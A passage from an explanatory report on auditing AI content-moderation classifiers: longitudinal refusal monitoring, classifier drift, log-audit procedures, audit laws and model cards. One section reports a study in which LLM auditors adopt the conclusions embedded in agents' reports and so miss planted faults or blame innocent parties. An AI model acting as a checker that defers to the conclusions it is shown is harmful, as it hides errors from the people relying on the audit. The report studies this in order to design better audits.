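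| Running the model snapshot | The snapshot flags 18 of the reports under version 8 and one under version 7 | The service used this snapshot on the day |

An auditor with all three kinds of access can close most of these gaps, because the logs link the snapshot to the day. People have to judge separately whether the 18 removals were right.

If the service runs gpt-oss-safeguard, the auditor can download the weights and compare their hash with the one in the release manifest. If it uses GPT-5.4, the service has no weights to hand over, so the auditor can only send requests to the same named snapshot.

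### What repeated queries can show

AI Watchman, a monitor that Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, needs only query access. It tracks what hosted language models refuse to write, under company policies that outsiders can't fully see. It works as follows:

1. The researchers chose 421 topics, 401 from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and 20 from research on Chinese censorship.
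2. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on these topics and fixed each page to one revision, so the text never changes.
3. Every two weeks, the system asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat each page. DeepSeek gets the pages in English and in Chinese. OpenAI's moderation endpoint gets them every week.
4. Software counts a refusal when the answer contains an error code or a phrase such as "I can't repeat".

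In the summer of 2025, GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the pages and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%. The moderation endpoint flagged 2.4%, and DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. These rates reflect more than content policy. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in 69.8% of its refusals, including a refusal of a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, yet it repeated longer pages more than 380 times.

Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals of pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. OpenAI had announced no such change, and neither GPT-5 nor the moderation endpoint showed a rise. The rise may be due to chance, because the researchers collected only about ten pages per topic, so refusals probably went from two pages to six. If four pages changed, and each was equally likely to change in either direction, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight.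 Across 421 topics, a few such shifts are likely.

Repeating the queries helps rule out chance. When refusals of pages on abortion rose in September, Dai and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 four pages 100 times each.

| Page | Result in the regular run | Explicit refusals in 100 new runs |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Answered | 75 |
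| Skilled worker (control) | Answered | 0 |

A single query can mislead, as it did for the third page, where the regular run happened to return one of the less common answers. The reruns also could not measure the change itself, because nobody had sent these pages 100 times in August and the earlier refusal rates are therefore unknown. Dai and colleagues conclude only that refusals "did likely increase".

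Even careful measurement of a change doesn't show what caused it. In the notation *v = f(P, x, M, s)*, the researchers held the item *x* constant, so a lasting change in the result must come from the policy, the model or the serving settings, which outsiders can't tell apart. OpenAI could have edited the instructions for GPT-4.1 alone, replaced its weights or updated the software that runs it. Dai and colleagues suggest that the company may have been testing a policy change on one model, but say the patterns could also come from random variation or other system updates. If a provider returned separate hashes of the policy, the model and the software with each answer, outsiders could at least see which part had changed.

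The video service is also difficult to audit because a human reviewer may have removed a given clip. Clips from registered news outlets always go to a reviewer, so the results of test uploads from such an account would reflect the reviewers' decisions as much as the classifier's.

Cost limits this kind of audit too. Dai and colleagues estimate that weekly runs on GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year, and that repeating each query to measure random variation could multiply this by a hundred. It would be cheaper to repeat only the queries whose results have changed, along with a few controls, as they did for abortion.

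### How an unannounced change spoiled earlier research

Researchers learned some years ago that a classifier can change while they are using it to measure something else. Many studies of how often language models produce abusive text relied on the Perspective API, a Google service that scores text for toxicity. Google retrains the underlying model from time to time, and the scores can change without an announcement.

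Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored old texts with the service in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. In a widely used set of about 99,000 prompts, 21,744 had counted as toxic when the set's makers scored them in 2020 or earlier. In February 2023, only 11,676 did, a drop of 46%, although the prompts were unchanged.

This distorted comparisons between language models. A researcher with a new method for reducing toxicity would score its output with the current API, then compare the result with figures copied from older papers. Because the newer scores were generally lower, the new method looked better than it was. HELM, a public ranking of 37 language models, had the same problem after less than six months. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored its stored texts, 13 models got a different toxicity result and 24 changed rank. One OpenAI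 model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

They recommend rescoring a control set, a fixed group of texts, whenever a model is added to a ranking. If the control set's scores change, the classifier has changed, and every earlier result needs rescoring. An auditor who returns to the video service each year also needs a control set. If the auditor replaces the test posts and the share removed rises from 60% to 70%, nobody can tell whether the service became stricter.

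### Auditing the logs

An auditor with access to the logs can look up which policy version the service applied to each post. The following procedure covers one month of the video service's records. The service deletes the text of most posts after 30 days, so the auditor has to draw the samples during the month or rely on the 1% of posts that the service keeps longer.

1. Draw the sample. The auditor first gets the latest checkpoint from the outside party that holds it, and only then picks record numbers at random, so that the service can't alter the chosen records beforehand. Because a purely random sample would contain too few news reports about challenges, the auditor samples each group separately, for example 400 flagged posts, 400 allowed posts about challenges and 3,000 posts that the pre-filter dropped.

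2. Check each record's hash against the checkpoint. A mismatch goes into the audit report whatever the record contains.

3. Match each verdict to the version then in force. The auditor works out from the upload time which policy version should have applied, and compares it with the release in the record. A post uploaded at 09:04 on 2 November may have a version 7 verdict because the servers were still switching. A post uploaded at noon has no such excuse. The auditor also hashes the archived policy prompt, to confirm that it is the text named in the manifest.

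4. Re-execute the flagged and allowed posts 20 times each under the original release. Jitter means that a single contradiction proves little, but the sample as a whole is informative. Take 100 posts on which about 90% of the new runs give the same verdict. If the runs are independent and the log is genuine, the recorded verdict is simply one more run, so it should be the less common one for about ten of the posts. If it is the less common one for 40 posts, the service probably used a different model or different settings. If this never happens, someone may have replaced the original verdicts with cleaner ones.

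5. Have two people label every sampled post under the version that applied to it. They see neither the verdict nor the cited rule, the reasoning or any appeal.

The last step produces the error rates. If the reviewers find that 32 of the 400 flags were wrong, the error rate for flags is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 11%. Violations are harder to rule out among the posts that the pre-filter dropped. Even if the reviewers find none in a sample of 3,000, the true share of violations could still be 0.1%. With 980,000 dropped posts a day, that would be 980 missed violations a day.

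Labelling is the slowest step, but an audit that skips it can miss many errors. In 2025, Amazon scanned images from the public web before using them to train AI models, and filed about 1.1 million reports of suspected child sexual abuse material. Human reviewers found that 99.60% of the reports were false positives, and Amazon retracted them.

### Finding decisions that nobody recorded

All five steps start from a record, so they can't reveal a decision that the software never logged. To find one, the auditor has to start from a source outside the log.

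The upload system keeps its own list of posts, and the auditor can look for each post number in the decision log. Comparing only the totals is risky, because 500 missing records and 500 duplicates would cancel out. The auditor can also collect removal notices from users and look up the decision behind each one.

A third method is to upload test posts from ordinary accounts and later search the log for them. As with the flagrant violations in re-certification, detecting a small failure rate requires a large sample. If the software randomly fails to record 1% of decisions, 300 test posts give the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 posts for the same chance.

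Gaps in real logs are rarely random. For example, if staff can remove videos by hand with a tool that doesn't write to the log, ordinary test uploads will never reveal the missing entries, but users' removal notices will. An auditor should therefore combine the methods.

### AI checkers that adopt a conclusion

The log audit requires two people to label 3,800 posts, so auditors will be tempted to use another language model instead. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) tested how well a model audits reports that already contain a conclusion. The experiment simulated a supply chain rather than content moderation. Six AI agents handled a product in turn, from certifying the raw material to receiving the product in a shop, and each filed a report. In half of the cases, Arslan planted a fault at one of the first five steps. Another model then acted as the auditor and named the step where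 the fault began.

Arslan had preregistered a different hypothesis, that agents who share responsibility report fewer problems as the chain gets longer, but the data did not support it. The results about the auditor come from analyses that were partly planned as descriptive and partly exploratory, although some later replications followed protocols fixed beforehand.

The auditor tended to adopt whatever the agents suggested. When there was no fault but the agents raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34.4% of cases with GPT-4.1 mini agents and 62.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. When there was a fault but no GPT agent had named its true origin, the auditor found the origin in 4.1% of cases, compared with 20% for random guessing. With the original documents from the same cases instead of the agents' reports, the auditor found it in 60.3%.

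To isolate the cause, Arslan deleted the clause naming the suspected origin in each report and left the observations unchanged. These are the results for the GPT agents.

| The agents' suggestion was | Auditor correct with the clause | Auditor correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| Right | 70.5% | 55.7% |

The stronger auditors GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also did 8.5 to 39.0 percentage points better without the clause when the suggestion was wrong. In a second simulation, about software delivery, deleting the clause helped even more and did not clearly hurt performance when the suggestion was right.

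Arslan also reports that the auditor made no accusation in any of the 7,996 cases where there was no fault and every agent stayed silent. He takes this as a sign that the auditor raises almost no problems on its own. But making no accusation was correct in those cases. Faulty cases in which every agent stayed silent would better test whether the auditor can find a problem by itself.

For an audit of the video service, the fields to remove from the checker's view are the classifier's verdict, the cited rule and the reasoning. Arslan advises against always removing such fields, because a reliable suggestion helps the checker. That advice suits a system meant to be right as often as possible, but an auditor wants to find errors. To compare two hypothetical checkers, suppose the classifier is wrong on 100 of 1,000 posts.

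| | Sees the verdict | Doesn't see the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts it disputes | 10 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Right verdicts it disputes | 20 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Posts it judges correctly | 890 | 870 |

The checker that sees the classifier's verdict is right more often than the one that doesn't, but it finds only a sixth as many errors. It would also estimate the classifier's error rate at 3%, when the true rate is 10%. The checker that doesn't see the verdict would estimate it at 15%, so people still need to review the posts where it disagrees with the classifier, and a sample of the rest.

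The checker's instructions also affect its answers. In an earlier run, Arslan told the auditor in the prompt that a fault had been introduced, and the auditor accepted this in 62.3% and 83.3% of the cases that had no fault and no alarm. A moderation checker should get the policy, the post and a neutral question about whether the post breaks a rule.

### Laws on independent audits

Laws that require an outside audit mostly set a yearly interval, while a policy team can edit a prompt every week.

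| Rule | Who needs an audit | Policy edits between audits |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Very large platforms and search engines, at least once a year | No new audit, but the next one can examine them |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the most capable AI models with revenue above $500 million, every year from 2028 | No new audit; a new or substantially modified model needs a public report |
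| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Developers who seek certification from a private body | Depends on that body's rules |
| California AB 1405, as introduced in 2025 | Nobody; it concerns the registration of AI auditors | Not covered |

Article 37 is the only one of the four that clearly covers content moderation. It applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so the video service may be too small. The auditor checks compliance with the act's duties, including those on terms, statements of reasons and complaints. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, and that access is enough to carry out the log procedure above. The act doesn't require a new audit when the platform changes its policy prompt.

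Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, requiring audits of how developers manage catastrophic risks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, California and New York law have no equivalent audit duty, and violations of the Illinois act can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The act also requires developers to update their safety frameworks every year and to report before releasing a new or substantially modified model, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. As with California's SB 53, a developer can probably rewrite a classifier's prompt without triggering a new report.

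A yearly audit can easily overlook a short-lived edit. An emergency rule that lasts 72 hours covers 0.8% of the year, so a random sample of 400 flagged posts would include about three from that period. The auditor should instead sample by release, with a minimum number of records for each substantive or emergency change. The service could also agree by contract to send the auditor every change-log entry and test report on the day of the release. If an edit changed more verdicts than the service's own notice threshold, the auditor could then examine it while the posts still exist.

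### A model card for a classifier that reads its policy

Published test results let outsiders check some claims without any access. They usually appear in a model card, which describes a model's training data, intended uses, performance and known weaknesses. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published one for a trained classifier that finds images of child sexual abuse. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* attributes the lack of such cards in this field partly to weak competition. In other fields, developers could choose among hundreds of models and passed over undocumented ones.

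The card shows that the main signal detected 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other groups, as Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that other suppliers publish no comparable figures, so nobody knows whether their classifiers do better.

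OpenAI also compared the new classifier with its existing system in internal tests. The new classifier flagged 48% fewer images and found about as many abusive ones, according to Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. The further claim that its flags were about twice as likely to be right follows from those two figures (1 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.9), so it isn't separate evidence. In tests on production images, reviewers confirmed 72% of the alerts, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*. That figure doesn't measure how many abusive images the classifier missed.

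One card can serve every customer of this classifier because its categories are fixed in its weights. A policy-reading classifier gets its categories from each customer's policy, so its card would need several more entries:

- the full text and hash of every policy used in the tests;
- how often the verdict changes when the testers remove the clause that decides it, and when they remove an unrelated clause;
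- the jitter and the excess flip rate under equivalent wordings, as on the Judge Card;
- accuracy at each level of reasoning effort, and with one policy or several in the prompt;
- accuracy in each language under a supplied policy.

The last entry is missing even for gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) includes a first test in several languages, but the company ran it in a chat setting and says it doesn't directly assess classification under a policy. A service with Spanish captions can't use that test to learn how well the model would apply version 8 to them.

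The supplier can't complete such a card alone, because it has never seen version 8. It can publish how the model behaves across a range of test policies. The video service would have to add results for its own policy prompt, broken down by groups that matter under that policy, such as news outlets and medical accounts. It would also have to publish updated results whenever a new release changes them.
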